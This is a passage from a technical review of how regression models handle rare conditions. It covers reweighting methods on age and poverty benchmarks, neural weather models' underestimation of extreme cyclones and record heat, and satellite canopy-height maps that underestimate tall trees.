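On AgeDB, the gap in error between the many and few ranges shrank from seven years to less than half a year. Most of this reduction came from the pretrained model, whose few-range error was only 8.23 years before any fine-tuning. Pretraining supplies information about faces that the benchmark's training set lacks. The model may also have seen some of AgeDB's web photographs during pretraining, which would make the comparison with smaller networks less fair.

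On IMDB-WIKI, predictions for ages with few training examples were still off by about 20 years. Wrong labels may explain part of this error. The dataset's recorded ages go up to 186, so some of the rarest labels must be wrong, and methods that give rare values more weight also give these wrong labels more weight.

Researchers have also improved networks of conventional size. *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression* (2025) adapts an optimiser that looks for parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It reports a few-range error of 7.93 years on AgeDB, down from 10.69. *More Data or Better Algorithms* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate artificial training features, which cut the few-range error on AgeDB from 12.38 to 10.53 years and left the many-range error unchanged at 6.9. Adding label and feature smoothing lowered the few-range error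 to 9.03 but raised the many-range error to 7.33.

### Repeated tests with smaller gains

*More Data or Better Algorithms* also gives AgeDB results for earlier methods, some of which show much smaller gains than other papers report. Feature smoothing alone left the few-range error at 12.54 years, slightly worse than plain training. Three versions of Balanced MSE, which calculate the integral in different ways, lowered it to about 10.8 years but raised the many-range error by about a quarter of a year. ConR and RankSim (which trains features to follow the order of the ages) both had few-range errors of 11.69 years, while Du and colleagues list 9.21 and 9.89, respectively. Different settings or combinations with other techniques may explain part of the difference.

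Some new methods still improve accuracy in one range while reducing it in another. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) adds a new treatment of uncertainty to earlier techniques. In one of its comparisons, adding this treatment to feature smoothing reduced the few-range root mean square error from 1.905 to 1.845 but increased the many-range error from 0.464 to 0.494. Adding it to label smoothing reduced the many-range error and left the few-range error almost unchanged.

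Puetz and colleagues carried out the broadest re-evaluation, testing six methods on their nine sensor tasks with ten training runs each. Researchers had used one of the two face datasets for 18 of the 19 methods they surveyed, and had often compared methods on single runs. To combine tasks with different units, Puetz and colleagues divided a model's error by the error from always predicting the median of the training targets. Both errors give equal weight to equal-width bins of the true value. A score of 1 means the model is no better than always predicting the median.

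| Method | Average score over nine tasks (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|
| UVote | 0.173 ± 0.006 |
| Label smoothing | 0.200 ± 0.015 |
| Square-root weights | 0.208 ± 0.020 |
| Focal loss (extra weight on large errors) | 0.214 ± 0.012 |
| Plain training | 0.216 ± 0.016 |
| ConR | 0.234 ± 0.027 |
| Rank-N-Contrast | 0.331 ± 0.036 |

Only UVote was clearly better than plain training. It trains several output branches with different degrees of rebalancing and uses the prediction of the branch with the lowest estimated uncertainty. Like the pair of salinity networks that Ammar and colleagues combined, it avoids choosing one training mix for all conditions.

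Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For the air pollutant PM10, label smoothing lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.48, partly by reducing accuracy at common concentrations. On one of the car-handling tasks, every method did worse than plain training.

Results also varied most from run to run in the bins with the fewest examples. Across the nine tasks, the correlation between a bin's number of examples and the spread of its error over ten runs ranged from −0.57 to −0.95. The best methods did not weaken this relationship. A difference in few-range error between two single runs may therefore be due to chance, even when it is larger than any difference in the many range.

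### What a balanced test rewards

Tests that give rare values extra weight favour methods that trade accuracy in common conditions for accuracy in rare ones. On AgeDB, square-root weights raised the many-range error by 0.54 years but the overall test error by only 0.04. If the test photographs followed their natural frequencies, more would come from the many range, and the weights would raise the overall error by more. Someone who needs accurate ages for typical photographs would do better with plain training.

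A balanced test set can still contain only a small number of cases from the few range. On IMDB-WIKI, the overall error is 8.06 years and the many-range error is 7.23 years. These are so close that at least 89 percent of the test photographs must come from the many range, so the overall error is a poor measure of accuracy at rare ages.

The boundaries between the ranges depend on the number of examples per bin, so doubling a dataset can move bins from "few" to "medium" even though the imbalance is the same. Puetz and colleagues point out that the few range can also be imbalanced internally. For PM2.5, a measure of fine particles, it runs from about 300 to 1,000, but most of its cases are near 300. The few-range error was 160, lower than the 185 they found by weighting all equal-width bins equally, because the extreme values had little effect on it.

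These benchmarks usually report the size of the error but not its direction, so they do not measure bias within each region. An error of 20 years in the range with few training examples could come from consistent underestimates or from scatter in both directions.

These benchmarks also mostly balance by target rather than by input regime, which can hide errors that depend on something other than the target. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured age-estimation errors separately for five ethnic groups. With plain training, the average error was 7.3 years, but it was 9.2 years in the worst group. Balancing the test set by age would not reveal this difference.

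### Wealth from satellite images

PovertyMap, one of the datasets in WILDS, tests a regressor on rare and unseen groups. The regressor estimates a village's wealth index, which is based on household assets, from a satellite image that includes night-time lights. According to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), PovertyMap has 19,669 labelled images from 23 African countries, with five ways of dividing the countries between training and testing. The main score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and true wealth in countries absent from training, one for urban areas and one for rural areas.

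Koh and colleagues compared plain training with worst-group training (group DRO), which minimises the highest group loss, as in the experiments by Rolf and colleagues. For some models, suitable fixed group weights give the same result as worst-group training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) shows that this can fail for neural networks, because every choice of weights may lead to a solution that favours one group, while the best compromise lies between these solutions. In its classification experiments, worst-group training with strong regularisation could greatly outperform plain training. Giving small groups more weight was less reliable, and on one language task it lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. Without regularisation, a network can fit every training example, and both worst-group training and fixed weights then have less effect.

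Worst-group training did not help on PovertyMap. In unseen countries, it reached an overall correlation of 0.75 and a worst-group correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.78 and 0.45 for plain training. These differences are about as large as the variation across the five country splits, so they do not prove that the method hurts performance. Koh and colleagues used countries as the training groups, so the method did not directly target the gap between urban and rural areas.

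The low correlations within urban and rural areas do not necessarily mean larger errors. Wealth probably varies less within each kind of area than between them, and correlation falls when the true values vary less, even if the errors stay the same size. Correlation is also unaffected by some kinds of bias, such as adding the same amount to every prediction or shrinking all predictions halfway toward the mean. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 in known countries and 0.83 in ten held-out countries for a plainly trained network. That small drop does not rule out a substantial bias there.

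Xu and colleagues measured absolute errors instead, on their own version of PovertyMap. All 20 of its countries appear in the training data, but some wealth levels are rare or absent in particular countries. They defined a group as a combination of country and wealth bin, and used the same limits for the many, medium and few ranges. The last column of the table covers groups with no training examples.

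| Method | All | Worst country | Many | Few | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.504 | 0.679 | 0.256 | 0.494 | 0.744 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.522 | 0.750 | 0.485 | 0.464 | 0.748 |
| Square-root weights | 0.512 | 0.670 | 0.375 | 0.478 | 0.753 |
| Worst-group training | 0.492 | 0.648 | 0.376 | 0.470 | 0.757 |
| Smoothing across countries | 0.486 | 0.666 | 0.271 | 0.467 | 0.720 |

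Inverse-frequency weights reduced the error in target ranges with few training examples by 6 percent, but increased it in ranges with many examples by 89 percent. Worst-group training had a better balance of gains and losses and improved results for the worst-performing country. None of the weighting methods in the first four rows helped with combinations that were absent from training.

The last row is one of Xu and colleagues' own methods. In addition to smoothing over wealth within each country, it replaces the count n(b, a) for wealth bin b in country a with a weighted average over similar countries:

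ñ(b, a) = Σ K(a, a′) n(b, a′)

K is larger for countries whose wealth distributions are closer in Wasserstein distance. A wealth level that is rare in one country but common in similar ones therefore gets less extra weight. This weighting nearly matched the best result in the few range and only slightly worsened results in the many range.

The effect of simple weights depended strongly on the task. For age estimation, inverse-frequency weights increased the average error in every range, including the few range, where it rose from 7.2 to 7.7 years. Square-root weights lowered the few-range error to 6.9 years. For predicting a program's running time from its code, inverse-frequency weights reduced the few-range error by 13 percent and the overall error by 6 percent. The rankings of methods also changed between benchmarks. Rank-N-Contrast came last in Puetz and colleagues' comparison but had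 the lowest overall error when Xu and colleagues estimated air temperature from pictures of the sky.

Xu and colleagues' smoothing and worst-group training both need a group label for every training example. Xu and colleagues name this as a limitation, since the relevant attribute may be unknown or only partly recorded. Tuning can also require a balanced validation set. Yang and colleagues held one out in addition to a balanced test set, which left fewer examples of the rarest ages for training. Someone with only 15 measurements of a rare condition would have to choose between training on them and using them to set α, σ or the strength of a penalty.

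## Weather models: withheld storms and forecasts in use

On PovertyMap, none of the simple weighting methods reduced the error for combinations of country and wealth level absent from training. A benchmark like this can't show whether a regressor fails because it lacks examples of a condition or only because it lacks examples from a place. Weather models allow a more direct test, because researchers can delete one kind of storm from the training data and retrain.

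A neural weather model is a regressor with millions of outputs. It takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts the state a few hours later. Repeating this step gives a forecast for days ahead. Most of these models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet, an early neural weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. They wanted to test whether it could forecast "gray swans", physically possible events stronger than any in the training data. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm gets stronger.

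The researchers removed from the 1979–2015 training data every global snapshot in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the snapshots, roughly those with cyclones of Category 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. They made a control set of the same size by instead removing randomly chosen snapshots that had no strong cyclones. Two further sets each lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each set and five on the full data, 25 in all.

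The test storms were the 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours in ERA5. The study treats these storms as Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Strong cyclones in the training data | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | Strong intensification, but somewhat too weak |
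| All (random control) | 25% | About the same |
| None | 25% | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| None in one basin (western Pacific or North Atlantic) | about 13% or 2% | All storms in that basin intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

If a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted some strengthening, which slowed sharply near that threshold. If the forecast began a day after, when the storm was already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that the storm would weaken. The forecasts went about 8 hPa beyond the training limit, so the networks extrapolated slightly, but not nearly enough.

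In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in one day. In almost all forecasts from the full and control networks, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, but about a day late. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, it stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, which corresponds to a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 one.

The control shows that the smaller training set did not cause the failure. The usual accuracy scores did not reveal the failure, because the networks trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest cyclones about as well as the other networks did.

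The reduced training set still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because midlatitude storms often reach such values, but these examples did not help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat of condensing water vapour and have their strongest winds near the centre, whereas midlatitude storms get theirs from temperature contrasts and often have weak winds where pressure is low. Balancing these data by pressure alone would put both kinds of storm in the same bin and hide the absence of tropical cyclones.

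Sun and colleagues point out that weighting could not have fixed the failure, because the training set had no strong tropical cyclones to weight. Physical constraints might not have helped either. In a real cyclone, the pull of the low pressure balances the forces from the circling wind and the Earth's rotation. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre whether or not the training data included strong cyclones.

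### Learning from another ocean

The networks trained without strong cyclones from just one basin did much better on Category 5 storms there than the networks trained without strong cyclones from anywhere. On three of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, they were about as accurate as the networks trained on all the data. They were less accurate on the other ten, perhaps because fewer strong cyclones remained in the training data. About half of the strong cyclones removed in the worldwide experiment were from the western Pacific.

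The networks therefore depended much more on training examples of the same physical state than on examples from the same place, even though the inputs implicitly reveal location and the networks could have learned separate rules for each ocean. This suggests that balancing by geography matters less when the same physics operates in several places. Similarly, the errors of Yang and Gerber's wave emulator hardly differed between locations but grew steeply with the wind range.

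### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, examined three neural weather models' forecasts of a real storm that was unprecedented locally. In April 2024, the storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide. The highest value there in 1979–2020 was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres, while FuXi predicted about 25.

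They distinguish two ways a model could forecast such an event. In extrapolation, it generalises from weaker events at the same place. In translocation, it generalises from events elsewhere that were at least as strong and had similar dynamics. Translocation was possible here because the training data contained many storms of the same type with at least as much rain, up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours. Even at Dubai, the wind and humidity were each within their local range, and only their combination, which carried an unusual amount of moisture northward, was new.

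To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues continued training GraphCast on altered data. They capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres in 12 hours and left the Dubai data unchanged. The rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres. The network still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

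The forecast depended on data from elsewhere, but capping the rain is a harsher change than removing the storms. The network trained on examples in which a powerful storm brought only 30 millimetres, which lowers the conditional mean for such storms, so its forecast for Dubai might have dropped even if the original network could extrapolate. Retraining GraphCast without those storms would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive.

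The distinction affects what counts as a rare regime. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that an event that breaks the record at one location may have precedents in a global model's training data. The warming test of the wave emulators was closer to the cyclone experiment, because the stronger convective heating was outside the range of the emulators' training data.

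### Errors that grow with the size of the record

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied many local records instead of single storms. They defined a record as a value beyond any in the 1979–2017 data for the same grid cell and calendar month. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can account for many of the heat records by breaking them in neighbouring cells at once.

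They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The neural models were usually more accurate over all the data, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost all lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). The neural models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin over the old record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near a local value. HRES had much smaller biases, and its error for cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin increased.

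Zhang and colleagues see this as strong evidence that neural models have trouble extrapolating. The linear growth alone does not prove it, because even an ideal regressor shrinks its predictions toward the mean, which produces the same pattern when an analyst selects cases by their true values.

Two other results suggest that shrinkage is not the full explanation. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the old record, and HRES was still better. The advantage of HRES was also largest at short lead times, where an ideal average shrinks least because the outcome is least uncertain.

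The neural models in this comparison each give a single forecast, while probabilistic models produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same historical data. However, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' ranking for heat records. *Beyond the record* (2026) tests probabilistic forecasts of very rare extremes and disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes. The weakness that Zhang and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from single-value forecasts and not from neural networks in general.

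### Better tracks, but weak winds

Cyclone forecasts show why position and strength need separate scores. DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, tested four early neural models on northern hemisphere cyclones from May to November 2023. The neural models predicted tracks about as well as the best operational models, but they almost always weakened the storms in their forecasts, especially in the first 24 hours. Their intensity errors were larger than those of simple forecasts based on past averages and the storm's current strength.

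In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined the same question for three probabilistic models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN. They used 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025, and compared the forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For each storm, they turned the predicted positions into a smooth probability map and measured the probability density at the observed position.

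FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough forecasts to compare. Judging by the average scores, FGN typically gave the observed position about 2.5 times as much probability density as the ensemble did. GenCast beat the ensemble on 78 percent of the same storms. These scores leave out ensemble members that lost the storm entirely, but FGN also kept track of the storm in more members, 79 percent compared with 66 percent.

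For the first several days of the forecasts, FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds by similar amounts, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference. But after Chalumeau and colleagues removed the effect of a uniform error in strength, FGN was the best at predicting where the strongest winds would be.

ERA5 itself understates the peak winds of cyclones. The developers of GenCast and FGN first train the models on ERA5, then fine-tune them on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger winds. Fine-tuning did not eliminate the bias, and the predicted winds and pressures remained closer to ERA5's. This could be a lasting effect of the first training stage. But Chalumeau and colleagues caution that their two tests do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the tests used different storms and model versions.

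The models did keep the relationship between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the analyses. A correction after training might therefore restore some of the missing strength without changing the order of weak and strong storms. Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *TCBench*, a public benchmark of cyclone forecasts, that realistic intensities require either a correction after training or task-specific training.

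### Training on observed storm records

Google DeepMind chose the second option. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which uses the same general design as FGN. It trains on decades of ECMWF analyses and on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which give each storm's position, wind speed, pressure and size. The storm records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes for the gridded data.

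The network has separate outputs for storm properties. During training, the developers spread each storm's recorded values over a small disc around its centre and ignored these outputs everywhere else. The storm records are training targets, not inputs, so the network has to infer a storm's strength from the surrounding atmosphere.

In tests on storms from 2023 to 2025, the model predicted intensity better than HAFS, a high-resolution regional hurricane model run by the US government. On average, its forecasts of track, intensity and wind extent were as accurate as those that leading operational models issued at least a day later. In 2023–2024, its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble and 335 for GenCast.

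Google has published forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones in real time since June 2025. Forecasters often rely on a weighted average of several models' forecasts, and Alet and colleagues found that including WeatherNext Cyclones made such an average substantially more accurate.

The storm records corrected the target values, which weighting cannot do. Suppose the gridded data give a peak wind of 35 metres per second for a type of storm whose true peak is 60. Extra weight on these storms makes the network fit 35 more closely, whereas adding the observed value as a target moves the best prediction to 60. Most of the observed storms probably also appear in the gridded data, so the improvement likely came from better information about known storms rather than from more storms.

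The design may also have helped by giving storms more influence in training. Cyclones cover only about 0.5 percent of grid points in global climate simulations, according to earlier work that Chalumeau and colleagues cite, but the separate outputs contribute to the loss only where there is a storm, which resembles giving a rare regime a large weight. Training a version with the same outputs but with peak winds from the gridded data would show how much of the gain came from the corrected values.

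### Coarse grids

Grid points in ERA5 and most neural weather models are about 28 kilometres apart. A cyclone's strongest winds can occupy a ring narrower than that, so the grid averages them with weaker winds nearby. This limits the peak wind a forecast on this grid can show, even if the network fits its training data perfectly.

WeatherNext Cyclones uses the same coarse grid as input, yet it outperformed a regional model with a much finer grid. Alet and colleagues conclude that coarse atmospheric data contain more information about intensity than forecasters had recognised. The grid is therefore too coarse for a model's wind map to show the peak wind, but the network can still predict that peak as a separate number.

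Another solution is to let a physics-based model supply the fine detail. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes an example from the July 2023 floods in North China. A regional physics model gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain 3 days ahead when a global physics model supplied the conditions at its edges, and 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied them.

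### Losses that favour averages

Training on squared error blurs small weather features whose position is uncertain, because the forecast with the lowest expected error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a rainstorm with a peak of 10 units is equally likely to hit either of two neighbouring cells. A forecast that puts the full peak in one cell has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 in both cells always has an error of 50, although that outcome never occurs. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, an international comparison of weather models, describe how networks learn to lower their error by leaving out small features that they cannot place accurately.

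FuXi's forecasts for Dubai show this effect separately from rarity. Its five-day forecast peaked at about 25 millimetres, but its one-day forecast reached 44. The event was equally rare for both forecasts, so the lower five-day peak must come from something that grows with lead time. Sun and colleagues found that FuXi's rainfall maps lost small-scale variation as the forecast went on, while GraphCast's lost only slightly more after the first day. They suggest that FuXi's training contributed to this loss, because part of that training minimises errors up to 13 days ahead, when small features are unpredictable, whereas GraphCast's training extends to only three days.

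Many probabilistic models avoid squared error. FGN and FourCastNet 3 train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for ensemble forecasts x_i and an outcome y is

CRPS = average of |x_i − y| − ½ × average of |x_i − x_j|

The second average runs over pairs of ensemble members, so the score rewards spread as well as closeness to the outcome. If the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a large ensemble split evenly between 0 and 10 scores 2.5. An ensemble with every member at 5 scores 5, which is worse.

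Even with this loss, FGN's peak winds were too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues found that its 2025 forecasts had more small-scale variation in wind than the analyses did, so general blurring is unlikely to explain the weak peaks. Other possible causes include training data that understates wind speeds and a shortage of strong storms in that data.

### Scarcity, and where new extremes can come from

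A weather model can underpredict rare storms even when its training data include them. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest rainfalls from midlatitude storms in 2020–2023, each with about 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data contained stronger examples, but its five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 millimetres. The scarcity of such storms and the blurring of forecasts probably both contributed, but this comparison cannot show how much each did. If scarcity is the main cause, giving more weight to the extreme storms already in the training data might help.

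Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, could measure this kind of error more precisely because they worked in a simulated climate. They trained an emulator on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model, and used it to generate 50,000 summers. The frequency of heatwaves in these summers did not match that in 50,000 summers from PlaSim itself, even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade, of which the training data should contain about ten.

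They then used the emulator to guide the climate model instead of replacing it. They ran 400 PlaSim simulations side by side, pausing them at intervals so the emulator could forecast which were heading for a heatwave. The algorithm duplicated those and stopped others that looked less likely to produce one. After correcting for the duplication, they could estimate the frequency of heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years. For the rarest events, the method was up to about 100 times as efficient as running the climate model without guidance.

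Duplicating simulations differs from repeating rare examples in a training set because the copies develop differently after the split, so each can add a new heatwave that follows the climate model's equations. Lancelin and colleagues suggest training future emulators on these events but have not yet tested whether this improves predictions. Sun and colleagues recommend the same approach for the cyclones that their networks could not forecast. The accuracy of the added events depends on the physical model, which may itself misrepresent real extremes.

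There is some evidence that a network can produce storms beyond its training data without such help. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model called StormGen on hourly rainfall in southeast Texas. They withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, then generated 32 versions of each from its first hours of rain. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak.

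StormGen's task was different from the one FourCastNet failed. The researchers told StormGen to generate an extreme storm, so it did not have to predict whether the first hours of rain would develop into one. They had also withheld extreme combinations of duration and intensity, so the remaining storms could still include very long or very intense ones, but none that were both.

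## Released models with sparse training regimes: forest height and atomic forces

Most of the evidence so far comes from the ocean and the atmosphere, but two other kinds of widely used regressor also have known errors in rare conditions. Networks that estimate forest height from satellite images underestimate the height of the tallest trees, and networks that calculate the forces between atoms underestimate those forces when the atoms are far from their resting positions. A satellite image is only an indirect clue to a tree's height, whereas the positions and elements of the atoms almost completely determine the forces.

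### Mapping tree height

Researchers use canopy height to estimate how much carbon a forest stores, so errors in height carry over into the carbon estimates. GEDI, a NASA laser instrument on the International Space Station, measures height by timing the light that returns from treetops and the ground. It samples separate spots about 25 metres wide, which cover at most 4 percent of the land surface. To fill the gaps, researchers train neural networks to predict GEDI's height measurements from ordinary satellite images.

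Estimates in canopy height maps tended to level off at 25 to 30 metres, even where the trees were much taller. Lang, Jetz and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this known weakness in *A high-resolution canopy height model of the Earth*. They trained five networks on 600 million laser measurements, each paired with a 150-metre-wide patch of a satellite image. They included latitude and longitude as inputs so the networks could learn the typical heights of each region. They also combined predictions from several networks and from repeated images of the same place.

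Finally, they sorted the laser heights into 1-metre bins and weighted each example by the inverse square root of the number of examples in its bin, as in the age benchmarks. A bin with a hundredth as many examples as another therefore had a tenth of the other's total weight. Full inverse-frequency weights worked less well.

Lang and colleagues used the weights only after ordinary training had finished, and only to retrain the last layer, which outputs the height. The networks therefore still extracted the same information from each image, and the weights could change only how the last layer converted it into metres.

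### Errors by height and by region

Lang and colleagues held out a fifth of the 100-kilometre map tiles within GEDI's range and tested their map there. They compared it with an earlier global map, UMD. The table shows each map's bias relative to the laser measurements.

| True height | UMD map | Map by Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 m | Almost none | Too high in places |
| 5–20 m | Too low | About 2 m too high |
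| 20–35 m | Too low, increasingly so above 30 m | Less than 1 m |
| Above 35 m | Much too low | Too low, increasingly so with height |
| Average over 5-metre intervals | −7.1 m | −1.7 m |

The newer map is much better for tall trees but overestimates the height of short vegetation. Because short vegetation is so common, the map's bias over all the held-out measurements is +1.3 metres. Lang and colleagues describe this bias as a trade-off for better estimates of tall canopies.

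The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. The UMD map uses a different satellite, coarser pixels and a separate model for each region. It also defines height as the level by which 95 percent of the laser energy has returned, instead of 98 percent. This definition gives slightly lower heights, which must account for some of the map's negative bias.

The newer map's bias also varies between ecosystems. It is close to zero in deserts and averages about +2.5 metres in mangroves, tundra and tropical coniferous forests. GEDI does not measure north of 51.6°N, so the training data include very few tundra measurements, and those are noisy.

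Airborne laser surveys provided an independent test. Across 12 regions within GEDI's range, the UMD map had an average bias of −4.5 metres and the newer map +1.7 metres. In the tall forests of Oregon and Gabon, where canopies average 28 to 36 metres, the UMD map was 19 to 23 percent too low, while the newer map's errors ranged from 13 percent too low to 10 percent too high. In 12 regions north of GEDI's range, the newer map's average bias was only +0.5 metres, although it had no training examples from those latitudes.

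### Scarcity and saturation

Lang and colleagues attribute the underestimation of tall trees partly to their rarity. By their estimate, trees taller than 30 metres cover only 5 percent of the land. But if the training data had the same share, 30 million of its 600 million examples would still be of tall trees, so a simple shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the error.

Another cause is saturation, where the satellite signal barely changes with height once a forest is tall and dense. Suppose the signal follows 1 − exp(−h/10), where h is the height in metres, and has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. At a height of 10 metres, the signal rises by 0.037 per metre, so the noise causes a typical height error of about 0.3 metres. At 40 metres, the signal rises by 0.0018 per metre, and the error grows to about 5.5 metres.

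If heights in each kind of forest vary with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the shrinkage factor for noisy inputs is above 0.99 around 10 metres but only about 0.46 around 40 metres. For a tree 5 metres taller than its neighbours in the 40-metre forest, the model would then predict a height 2.7 metres too low on average. Adding more examples of tall trees would not make the signal change more with height.

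Rarity and saturation also reinforce each other. When an image contains less information about height, the prediction depends more on which heights are common. Reweighting by height therefore raises predictions for tall forests and for shorter ones that look the same, which is consistent with the errors in Lang and colleagues' map.

Using spatial patterns in the image, such as canopy texture, can reduce the saturation itself. In earlier work by Lang and colleagues, accuracy for tall trees dropped substantially when the network could not use these patterns. Part of the apparent limit at 25 to 30 metres therefore came from methods that processed each pixel separately.

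*ECHOSAT* (2026), which maps canopy height over several years, reports errors that generally grow with height but are relatively small for tall trees in the Amazon and the Congo Basin. It suggests that these forests may have a more uniform structure. Shrinkage toward the local average would also cause less error there, because most of the trees are tall and that average is already high. Errors in the salinity experiment were similarly small in the far south of the ocean, as long as the training data gave the right average for that region.

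### Sampling more tall trees

Brandt, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of balancing more directly in *CHMv2*. CHMv2 is a global map with a resolution of about 1 metre. Its network starts from a model pretrained on unlabelled images and learns heights from airborne laser surveys. In one experiment, Brandt and colleagues fixed the mix of heights in each training batch. For their main dataset, 20 percent of the examples had trees above 35 metres and 10 percent had vegetation below 1 metre.

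This sampling reduced the mean absolute error for trees above 35 metres by at least 2 metres, while the overall error stayed at 3.07 metres. The error for shorter trees may still have risen slightly. If trees above 35 metres made up 2 percent of the test data, a 2-metre improvement for them would lower the overall error by only 0.04 metres, and an increase of about 0.04 metres for shorter trees would cancel it.

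Changing the loss also helped. The original loss compared the logarithms of the heights, so predicting 36 metres for a 40-metre tree counted about the same as predicting 0.9 metres for a 1-metre shrub. Brandt and colleagues gradually replaced it with a loss close to the absolute error in metres, which gives tall trees more influence. On data from the United States, the average bias fell from 0.9 to 0.1 metres and the mean absolute error from 1.55 to 1.35 metres, so reducing the bias evidently did not require accepting a larger overall error.

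Brandt and colleagues also replaced training data from a network of sites in the United States with data from several continents. This reduced the average bias on their global test set from 2.2 to 0.9 metres and the mean absolute error from 3.9 to 3.5 metres.

The finished map had a mean absolute error of 3.0 metres on that test set, compared with 4.9 for the UMD map and 8.4 for Lang and colleagues' map. This reverses the two older maps' ranking in the 2023 comparison, probably in part because the tests define height differently. Lang and colleagues' map estimates the height of the highest treetop within a circle 25 metres wide, which is usually greater than the canopy height at a given point inside the circle.

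CHMv2 still underestimates the tallest canopies. The network can predict heights up to 96 metres but rarely goes above 74, which Brandt and colleagues attribute to the concentration of training data below that height. The underestimation also depends on the quality of the input image, and is worst when the trees are leafless or the sun is low.

### Eucalypts in Brazil

An independent test in Brazil found much larger errors. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) compares CHMv2 with a regional network trained on airborne laser data from the state of São Paulo. The table gives each map's mean absolute error in metres.

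| Test area | CHMv2 | Regional network |
|---|---|---|
| São Paulo test patches | 4.14 | 2.26 |
| Southern Bahia | 3.92 | 2.82 |
| Santa Catarina | 4.47 | 3.48 |
| Rio Claro | 13.23 | 5.47 |

Rio Claro has a mixture of old eucalypt stands and native vegetation, with an average canopy height of 28 metres. CHMv2 underestimates this height by 42 percent, or about 12 metres, which accounts for most of its 13-metre error.

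The type of forest may have been rare in training, since tropical ecosystems supplied only about 5 percent of CHMv2's training samples. A height of 28 metres is not extreme for the model, whose training included extra examples above 35 metres.

The regional network was more accurate in all four areas, but local training data may not be the only reason. The network also used elevation data and radar measurements, including a long-wavelength signal that penetrates deeper into the canopy and saturates later than an optical image. Its score on the São Paulo test patches probably overstates its accuracy, because 99 percent of them border a training patch. At Rio Claro, in the same state, its error was more than twice as large.

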